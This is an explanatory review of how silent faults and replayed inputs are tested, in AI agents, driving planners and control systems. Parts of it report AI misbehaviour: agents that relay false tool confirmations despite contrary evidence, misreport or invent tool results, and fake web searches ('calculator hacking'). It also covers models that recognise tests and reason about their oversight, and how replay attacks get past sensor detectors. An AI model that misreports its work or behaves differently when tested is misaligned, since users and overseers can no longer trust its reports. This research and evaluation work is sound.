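Xu ran 7,513 trials on each platform, but the trials reuse 96 model responses recorded in advance from 24 constructed cases. No model made a decision after a fault, so the results describe the software around the model and do not show whether a model would retry, check or give up. The simpler configurations also had no protection against repeats, so they were bound to do worse on that measure. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

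When a confirmation is lost, a change has been made but not reported. A false acknowledgement instead reports a change that never happened, and Xu's ten fault classes do not include this fault. Reconciliation starts only after a crash or a missing response, so a false "success" message would probably not trigger it.

### Messages between agents

In some systems several agents divide the work, and one agent's message becomes the next agent's evidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into such messages on 100 tasks, including web shopping, site administration and software repair. They used three models and three arrangements of agents:

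- Sequential: a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision.
- Hierarchical: a supervisor delegates to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- Flat: the sequential chain, plus a direct path that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

The main experiment lost the request to the worker or interfered with the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 reached their target, and 80.2% of those runs ended in failure. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the agents carried on without rejecting the message or stopping. They had complete records of detection for 8,335 failures:

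| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning of the evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost | 0% |
| Evidence past its deadline | 0% |

Failure rates ranged only from 73.4% for timeouts to 85.5% for partial content. Visible faults were therefore nearly as damaging as incomplete messages, which can still look like proper ones. An absent message stops the work, and agents may notice the loss but have no way to recover the information.

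Whether agents can recover a page's lost contents depends on what they receive later. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs on site-administration tasks in which a page's contents were lost on the way to the agents. In 82 of these runs, the agents later received another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. But its direct path carries a copy of the evidence made before the injector acts, so the injected fault cannot affect that copy. The result shows the value of an intact second copy but is weak evidence about flat arrangements in general. In a separate test of protective measures, recovery failed when the same fault reached every path.

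The scoring also affects these figures. In one silent failure, the message lacked three required pieces of evidence, but the verifier accepted it. The run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete, even though the final answer matched the expected one and would have satisfied a user who wanted only the answer.

Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the network underneath the agents to see which message faults this caused. Network delays led to late messages or timeouts. Corrupted data packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message, presumably because network protocols detect damaged packets and resend them. Altered or incomplete evidence is therefore a more realistic model of bugs in the software that handles messages than of transmission errors.

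In a long chain of agents, a short delay can lengthen the run by much more than the delay itself. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* reports tests with ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. A single one-second delay in a model call lengthened the whole run by 48.1 seconds on average, and the same delay in a message between agents lengthened it by 59.2 seconds. The medians were much lower, at 13.9 seconds for the model call and 6.6 seconds for the message. ChatDev's runs vary even without a fault, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation.

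### Model size

The protocol study has the most direct comparison of model sizes, because its two models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, both belong to OpenAI's open gpt-oss family. Without faults, their average scores were similar, at 8.1 for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger. With faults, the smaller model finished 95.6% of runs and the larger one 91.1%. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.2 to 9.3 percentage points, so the two may finish equally often.

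The researchers also calculated the share of its fault-free score that each model kept when they injected faults. The estimated difference in this share between the models was −0.009, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The average score with faults was only about 0.4 of the score without them, so this interval includes a large advantage on either side. The experiment found no advantage but could have missed one, which supports a more cautious conclusion than the paper's title, which states that scale does not provide fault tolerance.

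The larger model also encountered more faults per run (4.6 compared with 3.9), and its answers scored higher when it finished (3.68 compared with 3.26). It may therefore handle each fault at least as well as the smaller model and still finish less often.

Other comparisons suggest the same but do not isolate the effect of model size. Gupta found that GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was no more reliable. Zhou and colleagues changed either the model or the arrangement of agents in 1,408 faulted cases. With a different model, between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failed runs succeeded. With the flat arrangement, between 19.3% and 27.0% succeeded, partly because of its protected copy.

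The framework around the model might matter more, but the evidence is weak. In the protocol study, LangChain, a widely used framework, lost less of its score than the other two frameworks, but the difference was barely significant for one and not significant for the other. One competing framework also made many more tool calls and encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. In *AgentCheck*, the two control programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the same total.

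### When the counterevidence arrives

The false acknowledgement in the airline case is one of four fault types in SSCBench, which He and colleagues built on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers, tools and databases. The other three fault types change a value that a tool returns:

- The return date of a trip moves earlier and conflicts with the outbound flight in the same record.
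- A payment method appears under the wrong category, although its identifier is still correct.
- An ordered item appears with the wrong option, while the shop's product record remains correct.

There are 30 cases of each type. He and colleagues included a case only after showing that an agent could find evidence of the fault with its ordinary tools before using the affected fact. They tested a model on a case only if it had first completed the same task with no fault injected. They tested five models, three of them with three repetitions, for a total of 1,191 faulted runs.

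Evidence counts only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concerns the same record and request, is free of interference from the injector, and contradicts the false value when combined with what the agent already knows. For example, the agent can use the product record to refute a wrong option only after it has learned which product in the record the customer ordered.

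He and colleagues then record two times for each run:

- **T_E** is the step at which complete evidence against the fault has reached the model. If that never happens, T_E is infinite.
- **T_S** is the first step after the fault at which the agent uses the affected fact in a message or a tool call, correctly or not.

An agent adopts the fault if it treats the false value as true at least once.

Suppose a customer asks for a different flight in step 1, the agent requests the change in step 2, and the tool returns "success" in step 3 without changing anything. In one run, the agent tells the customer in step 4 that the flight has changed. It then looks up the reservation, and the old flight appears in step 6. Here T_S is 4 and T_E is 6, so the evidence came too late. In another run, the agent looks up the reservation first and receives the old flight in step 5, but in step 6 it still tells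 the customer that the flight has changed. Now T_E is 5 and T_S is 6. (The step numbers are illustrative, but both runs follow the example that He and colleagues give.)

The customer received the same false message in both runs, but the agent made different mistakes. When the evidence came late, the agent had trusted a confirmation that nothing had yet contradicted, and a rule requiring it to check the record before replying would probably have helped. That rule would have changed nothing in the run where the evidence came first, because the agent had already checked the record and disregarded the result.

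### Which claims the counts support

The main analysis uses one run for each combination of model and case, which leaves 141 runs with a false acknowledgement. The models differed greatly in when they checked the reservation. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
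| deepseek-flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

In 101 of the 141 runs the agent adopted the fault. The evidence reached the agent at some point in 44 of those, before first use in 17 and afterwards in 27. In the other 57 it never arrived. Each count supports a different claim:

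| Claim | Supporting runs |
|---|---|
| The agent passed on or acted on the false confirmation | 101 of 141 |
| It did so and received contrary evidence at some point | 44 |
| It did so although it already had the evidence | 17 |
| It did so first and received the evidence afterwards | 27 |
| It did so and never received the evidence | 57 |

Only 17 of the 44 runs can support the claim that agents ignore contrary evidence, because in the other 27 the agent had no such evidence when it made its mistake.

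The 17 also need the right denominator. Evidence arrived in time in 57 runs, so the agents disregarded it in 17 of 57, or 30%. The counts also imply that agents adopted the fault in all 84 runs without timely evidence. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two:

**101/141 = (57/141) × (17/57) + (84/141) × (84/84) ≈ 72%**

Both weights depend on whether the agents chose to check the reservation. The test measures how an agent handles a contradiction only if the agent checks; otherwise it measures only the failure to check. Agents with different weaknesses can therefore have the same overall rate. deepseek-v4-pro and gpt-5.6-terra adopted the fault in every run, but deepseek-v4-pro never received the evidence, and gpt-5.6-terra usually received it just after making the false claim. These results reveal little about how either model treats evidence that arrives in time.

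Models that checked in time also differed in how often they adopted the fault after seeing the evidence. gpt-5.6-luna did so in one of 29 runs, and deepseek-flash in at least 13 of 25. deepseek-flash still did better overall than deepseek-v4-pro, nominally the stronger model, because it checked at all.

Small changes to the test had a large effect on these habits. Some runs contained a cue that prompted the agent to read the reservation back. When He and colleagues removed the cue, the agent read the reservation back in only 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and had the evidence in time in none of them. It adopted the fault in all 115 runs, up from 76. Repeated runs of the same model on the same case fell into different timing categories in 11 of 89 groups.

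The runs in which agents checked early may differ from the others in other ways, so He and colleagues do not treat the timing as a proven cause. Another of their tests suggests that the evidence matters. When they changed the reservation record to agree with the false confirmation, adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56.

The agents also often adopted a false value when they had the evidence against it in time. The altered return date conflicted with the outbound flight in the same tool result, yet the agents adopted it in all 149 runs. They adopted the wrong payment category in 89 of 150 runs. They adopted the wrong item option in 15 of 25 runs where the evidence arrived in time and in 32 of 33 where it arrived late. The date runs are a stronger case of disregarded evidence than the 17 false acknowledgements.

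### Correction after the mistake

Evidence that arrived after the agent had first used the false information still had some effect. In 26 of the 27 false-acknowledgement runs with such late evidence, the agent had dropped the claim that the flight had changed by the end. When the agent had made the claim despite earlier evidence, it still held to the claim at the end in 14 of 17 runs. Late evidence worked less well against wrong item options, where 20 of 32 agents kept the false value.

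Withdrawing a false claim does not undo its effects. A customer who has already cancelled a hotel booking because of the first message gains little from the correction. For this reason, He and colleagues distinguish between preventing an error, revising it and undoing its consequences. They measured only prevention and revision.

Automatic scoring is least reliable where the agent never checks. He and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human judgements of 120 faulted runs. One was an adapted version of AgentRx, a tool that uses a language model to diagnose failed runs. It detected 93% of adoptions when the evidence arrived before the agent first used the false value and 90% when the evidence arrived later, but only 9% when it never arrived. A language-model judge, even when given a description of the specific fault, wrongly reported adoption in 16 of 20 faulted runs in which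 the agent had not relied on the false value. It detected that something was wrong in the run but attributed the error to the agent.

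## Recorded inputs replayed as a test

*AgentCheck* can replay recorded tool responses only until the agent makes a call that was not in the earlier run. Every replay test has this limit, because a recording of the old system can't show what would happen after the new system acts differently. Engineers still replay recordings because the inputs are real and exactly repeatable.

### A planner that brakes earlier

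Suppose a car drives along a street at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with another car 15 metres behind it. Two seconds into the recording, the old planner starts braking for a pedestrian at 4 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts one second later, brakes just as hard and stops one metre short. (The numbers are invented.)

A new planner detects the pedestrian sooner and brakes after half a second. On a real street, the driver behind would probably react one second later and again stop one metre short. In the replay, the following car stays on its recorded path and doesn't brake until three seconds have passed. It hits the virtual car at 3.25 seconds, while travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster. The test reports a collision even though the new planner is more cautious.

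Replaying recorded traffic can also hide a danger. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that changes lanes just in front of another vehicle. In the replay, the other vehicle continues as recorded, but a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve.

### Three ways to use a driving log

The simplest open-loop test measures the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. Tests can also run in closed loop, with the other road users either on their recorded paths or reacting to the tested car. The braking example comes out differently in each:

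| Test | Tested car | Other road users | Result for the new planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop distance score | Never carries out its plan | Play no part | An error of 16.5 metres after four seconds |
| Closed loop, recorded traffic | Moves and receives new images | Follow their recorded paths | A rear-end collision |
| Closed loop, reactive traffic | Moves and receives new images | Respond to the tested car | No collision, if the simulated driver reacts as a real one would |

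The condition in the last row is hard to meet. For *DriveE2E* (2025), Yu, Yang and colleagues rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in the CARLA simulator and filled them with traffic from 800 clips of roadside video. They kept the other road users on their recorded paths, partly because simulating so many reactions would take too long and partly because existing models of driver behaviour can become unstable at busy intersections. They acknowledge that this makes the interactions less realistic.

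They also scored the same planners in open loop. A planner called VAD had the smallest average distance error, 0.89 metres, compared with 1.08 metres for another called UniAD. In closed loop, however, UniAD succeeded in 47% of the scenarios and VAD in 35%. The planner with the largest distance error was also the worst in closed loop. It used only the car's own past motion, had an error of 8.36 metres and succeeded in 1% of scenarios.

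*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. An open-loop test places the planner only in situations that the recorded driver got into, so it never shows whether the planner can recover from its own mistakes. It also penalises safe alternatives to the recorded path, such as braking earlier. Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator and on the controller that carries out the plan.

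The recording may also be incomplete, because a car's cameras miss road users hidden behind other vehicles, so Yu and colleagues used high-mounted roadside cameras. When they removed every road user that the tested car's cameras would have missed, VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 out of 100, while a third planner's fell from 48.5 to 46.7. These changes could be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues report that scores normally vary by about five points between repeated CARLA runs.

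### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that checks a plan for safety instead of comparing it with the recorded path. It takes one four-second plan, simulates how a car would follow it among recorded traffic, and calculates a score between 0 and 1:

**Score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12**

NC checks for collisions that are the tested car's fault, and DAC checks that the car stays on the drivable area. The weighted average covers time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). This average is multiplied by NC and DAC, so a car that leaves the drivable area scores zero. The test is open-loop because the planner receives no new images while the car moves.

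Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic on 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners on both benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the simple distance error, they compared seven planners under a different closed-loop protocol and found no significant relation. (They report a correlation of −0.36, although the values in their table give −0.14.)

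With only eight planners, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The planners also differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation drops to 0.6. Developers usually choose between planners of similar quality, and the NAVSIM score is a much weaker guide for that than for ranking all eight.

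The largest disagreement is for the planner SafeDrive, which had the best results for collisions, road keeping and time to collision but ranked third on NAVSIM and only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the fifth place to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises as too slow. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the protocol used for these scores reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two planners that beat it on Bench2Drive.

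Progress had the highest correlation of any single component (0.83), while the collision check had only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on the collision check, so it could hardly separate them, and its lower correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. A correlation across different planners also can't show what happens when developers train one planner to score higher.

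### Training on the score

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared five planners before and after such optimisation. Four first learned to imitate human driving, then went through reinforcement learning with the NAVSIM score, or something close to it, as the main reward. The fifth, TOAD, searched while driving for a plan with a high predicted score.

The closed-loop tests used 288 difficult scenes with recorded traffic. Each run lasted four seconds, and the planner replanned every half second. Zhu and colleagues ran every scene in two ways. In one, a tracking controller steered a simulated car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it. The table gives the change in score after optimisation.

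| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, tracking controller | Closed loop, playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.035 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.001 | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five planners, the open-loop gains became losses in closed loop, but only with playback. Reactions from other drivers can't explain the reversal, since both closed-loop tests used recorded traffic. The open-loop column comes from a different, easier set of scenes, so only its signs can be compared with the other columns.

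The problem seems to arise when the planner repeatedly replaces its own plans. In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans predicted that the car would slow down. But half a second later, the next plan typically gave a higher speed than the previous one had predicted for the same moment, by 2.2 metres per second on average. Over the 288 scenes, optimisation raised road departures from 26 to 111 with playback, but lowered them from 66 to 27 with the tracking controller. When Zhu and colleagues made the car keep its first plan for the whole run, switching between the controller and playback changed the optimised planner's score by only 0.005. An open-loop test could not have revealed the problem because it scores a single plan.

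A physical car has a controller and can't jump to a planned position, so the tracking results are probably the better guide to how the planners would drive on a real road. But the simulator's public release uses playback, so another team could test the same planners and conclude that optimisation had made three of them worse.

Zhu and colleagues tested another planner, Plan-R1, with both recorded and reactive traffic. Reinforcement learning raised its closed-loop score by 0.034 with recorded traffic and by 0.067 with reactive traffic, so the recorded test showed the improvement but only half its size. The car's acceleration also became more abrupt in both cases, but this barely affected the score because its comfort check is pass/fail.

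A score can also leave out an important behaviour. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that were alike except that one in each pair ran against the direction of its lane, for 8.8 metres on average. The NAVSIM scores differed by 0.00002 because the original formula gives driving direction no weight. A newer version includes it.

### Replaying conversations before a release

Language-model developers can replay conversations in a similar way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method called Deployment Simulation in June 2026. It is meant to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

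1. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is the prefix.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another language model, with fixed instructions, grades each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast.
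5. After the release, the same grader assesses replies from real use, and the team compares the two rates.

For a chat without tools, this is an open-loop test, because the earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model and the user never answers the candidate model. If the candidate asks a clarifying question, for example, the test can't show how the conversation would have continued. OpenAI simulates only one reply because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

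The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information automatically removed. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to this part of ChatGPT's use.

Using the same grader before and after a release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's errors. If the grader misses about half of all false claims in both measurements, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is about twice the measured one.

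### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether Deployment Simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led models to misbehave. Over three releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7.

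Deployment Simulation does better than the Challenging Prompts baseline, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which the study counted as wrong. Without these three cases, Deployment Simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7 of 10. The headline figures also cover only large changes, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, Deployment Simulation was right 20 times and the baseline 16 times.

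Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows the rates, in cases per 100,000 replies, for five of the 20 categories the team tracked for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 was the previous model in the comparison.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
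| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning rejects | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much more accurate.

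Before GPT-5.4 came out, the team had publicly registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat exactly this assumption. The data did not support it. The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed outcome. For a forecast rate p and an observed rate q, the penalty per reply is:

**−[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]**

Deployment Simulation had a lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). A few common faults largely determined the average because q multiplies the first term. The forecast for misreported tool results was a clear success, but the losses from the forecasts for calculator hacking and for statements that contradict the model's own reasoning outweighed that gain.

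Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some faults are over a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the prediction instead.

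A second registered hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat estimates derived from Challenging Prompts. The final analysis favoured Deployment Simulation in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the history of this result matters:

- The forecasts registered on 6 March 2026, before the release, did not beat the baseline significantly (p = 0.13).
- After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic. It registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, and these did much better (p = 0.006).
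- The team then found and corrected an error that had weakened the baseline, which produced the final figure.

Williams and colleagues disclose all this and do not treat the final figure as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release therefore did not significantly beat either baseline.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies, and the audit found none. It is uncertain how well the audit can detect new problems, since the evidence is one past case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A later audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies found it, so the method would have revealed it before that release. But this fault was fairly common, and OpenAI says the method can't measure faults that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about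 a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Errors from the simulation and errors from old prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model than with the old one. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's, then comparing three rates.

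Suppose a fault occurs in 30 of 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies, in 10 simulated replies to GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and in 15 simulated replies to the old prefixes. (These numbers are invented.) The first two rates come from the same kind of conversation, so the factor of 3 between them is the error from the simulated environment. The last two come from the same simulation, so the factor of 1.5 between them is the error from the old prefixes. Written as ratios, the two errors multiply to give the total:

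**15/30 = (10/30) × (15/10)**

In this case the two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is wrong only by a factor of 2. A fairly accurate forecast can therefore contain two larger errors.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that runs the real service, which they say they have since corrected. If so, the forecast error on calculator hacking was largely an engineering fault. But they made this diagnosis afterwards, and only forecasts for later models can show whether the correction worked.

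The error from old prefixes may not stay small either. All the models were chat models from one series, released within months of one another. A new tool could change what people ask for, which would make old conversations a worse guide. Even with the same model, misbehaviour rates varied from week to week, often by more than between successive models. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

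### Simulated tools

Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the recording. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to write the tool results. They took about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and regenerated the last part of each session with GPT-5.5.

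The tool simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could receive the identical result;
- a copy of the program code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

The simulator can also use the original session to repeat real faults, such as a brief service outage. The session becomes less useful when the new model takes different actions from the old one, just as recorded traffic becomes less useful when a driving planner brakes earlier than the recorded car did.

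To measure realism, the team gave GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and the team had adjusted the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. A different model or a programmer might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

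Realistic tool results are useful only if the model misbehaves as often with them as with real ones. OpenAI checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions, and the misbehaviour rates were only just within the error bars of the real rates. This check is more relevant than the guessing test, but it covers only sessions for which OpenAI still had the complete code.

### How often models recognise a test

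A model that realises it is being tested may behave better. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how others oversee it. The comparison included tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer or user), tests for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), and SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks.

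| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model therefore judged replayed and real conversations to be tests at about the same rate. Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The conventional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions.

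In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies. The new model might notice the difference in style, which this experiment could not test. The result also covers only chats, and simulated tools could give the model other clues.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI developed the method, ran it on its own models, graded the replies with its own model and published the results. The public registration limited how far OpenAI could adjust the analysis afterwards, and the paper reports the hypothesis that the results did not support and a corrected error that had favoured the company's method. But nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison, because the conversations are private.

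As a partial substitute, Williams and colleagues ran the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. External testers also can't read the models' full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but that difference could be due to chance.

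Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat was much less useful for faults in agents' work, such as false claims about tool results or finished tasks. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat conversations are mostly short and contain little tool use, so the new model has few opportunities to make these mistakes.

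## Replayed and spoofed signals as attacks

Attackers can also use recordings, passing them off as live data in a replay attack. Spoofing is broader and covers any false signal, copied or newly made, that the receiver accepts as genuine. Both can cause silent faults, but unlike a defective cable, an attacker can choose the worst moment and adapt to a defence. Fault rates from ordinary use therefore don't predict how often attacks will happen, so researchers instead state what access the attacker has and measure what the attacker can do with it.

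### Why a genuine recording passes a plausibility check

Many control systems check their sensors against a model that predicts the next reading from the system's estimated state and the last command. The difference between the received and predicted readings is called the residual. A common detector squares the residuals, scales them by their normal spread and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold.

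Such a detector catches physically implausible readings, but a recording of normal operation contains none. Switching from live to recorded data may cause a jump, because the system is probably not in the state it was in during the recording. The jump soon disappears because the estimate follows the incoming readings. If the estimate starts 8 units away from the recording and each correction halves the gap, the gap is below 0.01 after ten steps. The controller then bases its commands on the recorded state, so it issues nearly the same commands as it did during the recording. Given those commands, the model predicts the recorded readings.

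*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia et al., 2026) cites earlier proofs that, in stable linear systems, the detection rate during a replay attack can fall to the false-alarm rate. A detector that raises an alarm in 1% of normal checks then also raises one in 1% of checks during the attack, so an alarm doesn't help operators tell whether an attack is under way. The paper shows that the detector can also fail in nonlinear systems.

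In *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026) describe attackers of a car's steering by their knowledge of the system, their ability to read its signals and their ability to change them. A replay attacker needs to read and change signals but needs hardly any knowledge of the system. Eslami et al. call an attack stealthy if the controller receives the same output as in a drive without an attack. While replaying old readings to the controller, the attacker can also send false commands to the actuators, and the old readings conceal the result.

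One defence attaches to each measurement a fresh random number that the receiver can verify. According to Chen and colleagues, this requires both ends to share information in advance or to have an extra communication channel. The defence also doesn't work if the false signal enters before the number is attached, for example from a screen in front of the camera.

### A secret signal in the command

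Watermarking tests whether sensor data respond to what the system is doing now. The controller adds a small secret random signal, the watermark, to each command, then checks whether later observations contain its effect. This can expose a replayed recording, which contains the effect of an old watermark instead.

In the simplest case, a reading y depends on the current state, the command and noise:

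**y = p + b(u + w) + n**

Here p is the contribution of the state, u is the ordinary command, w is the watermark and n is noise with variance σ². The factor b gives the effect of the command on the reading. The detector knows the command and the watermark, so it predicts p + b(u + w). With live data, only the noise remains:

**residual = n, with variance σ²**

During a replay, the reading contains an old watermark w′ and old noise n′. Suppose the recording matches the present in every other respect, which is the hardest case for the detector. The residual is then:

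**residual = b(w′ − w) + n′**

The old watermark, the current watermark and the noise are independent, so their variances add, even though one watermark is subtracted from the other:

**variance under replay = σ² + b²(old watermark variance + current watermark variance)**

If the noise variance is 1, b = 2 and both watermark variances are 0.25, the residual variance rises from 1 to 1 + 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 3.

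The average residual is still zero under replay, so the detector has to test for a wider spread, which takes several readings. If the signals follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives false alarms in 5% of normal checks, a single residual reveals the replay only about 26% of the time. Summing the squares of ten residuals raises this to about 81%, and using 20 raises it to about 96%. A faster sensor therefore shortens the detection delay, provided each reading adds new information.

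The watermark also disturbs the system it protects. In this example it adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the variance of the live reading, as much as the noise does. Halving the watermark's standard deviation cuts that disturbance to a quarter, but the residual variance during a replay reaches only 1.5 and detection takes longer. Other researchers have tried to reduce the disturbance by adding the watermark only periodically, or only when the residuals look suspicious.

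If b is zero, the watermark has no effect on the reading, so it can't reveal anything. For example, a camera that does not show the arm can't confirm that the arm moved. In a nonlinear system, the effect of a command also changes with the state, so a single b can't describe it. Chen and colleagues replace b with lower and upper bounds on how much a change in the command alters the output. The lower bound determines how well the watermark works, and the upper bound limits the disturbance it causes. They choose a watermark that balances detection against disturbance. The lower bound is zero unless the command affects the measured output directly, without first passing through the system's state, so some systems need a redefined output. They tested the method only in numerical simulations.

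### Watermarking a camera-controlled arm

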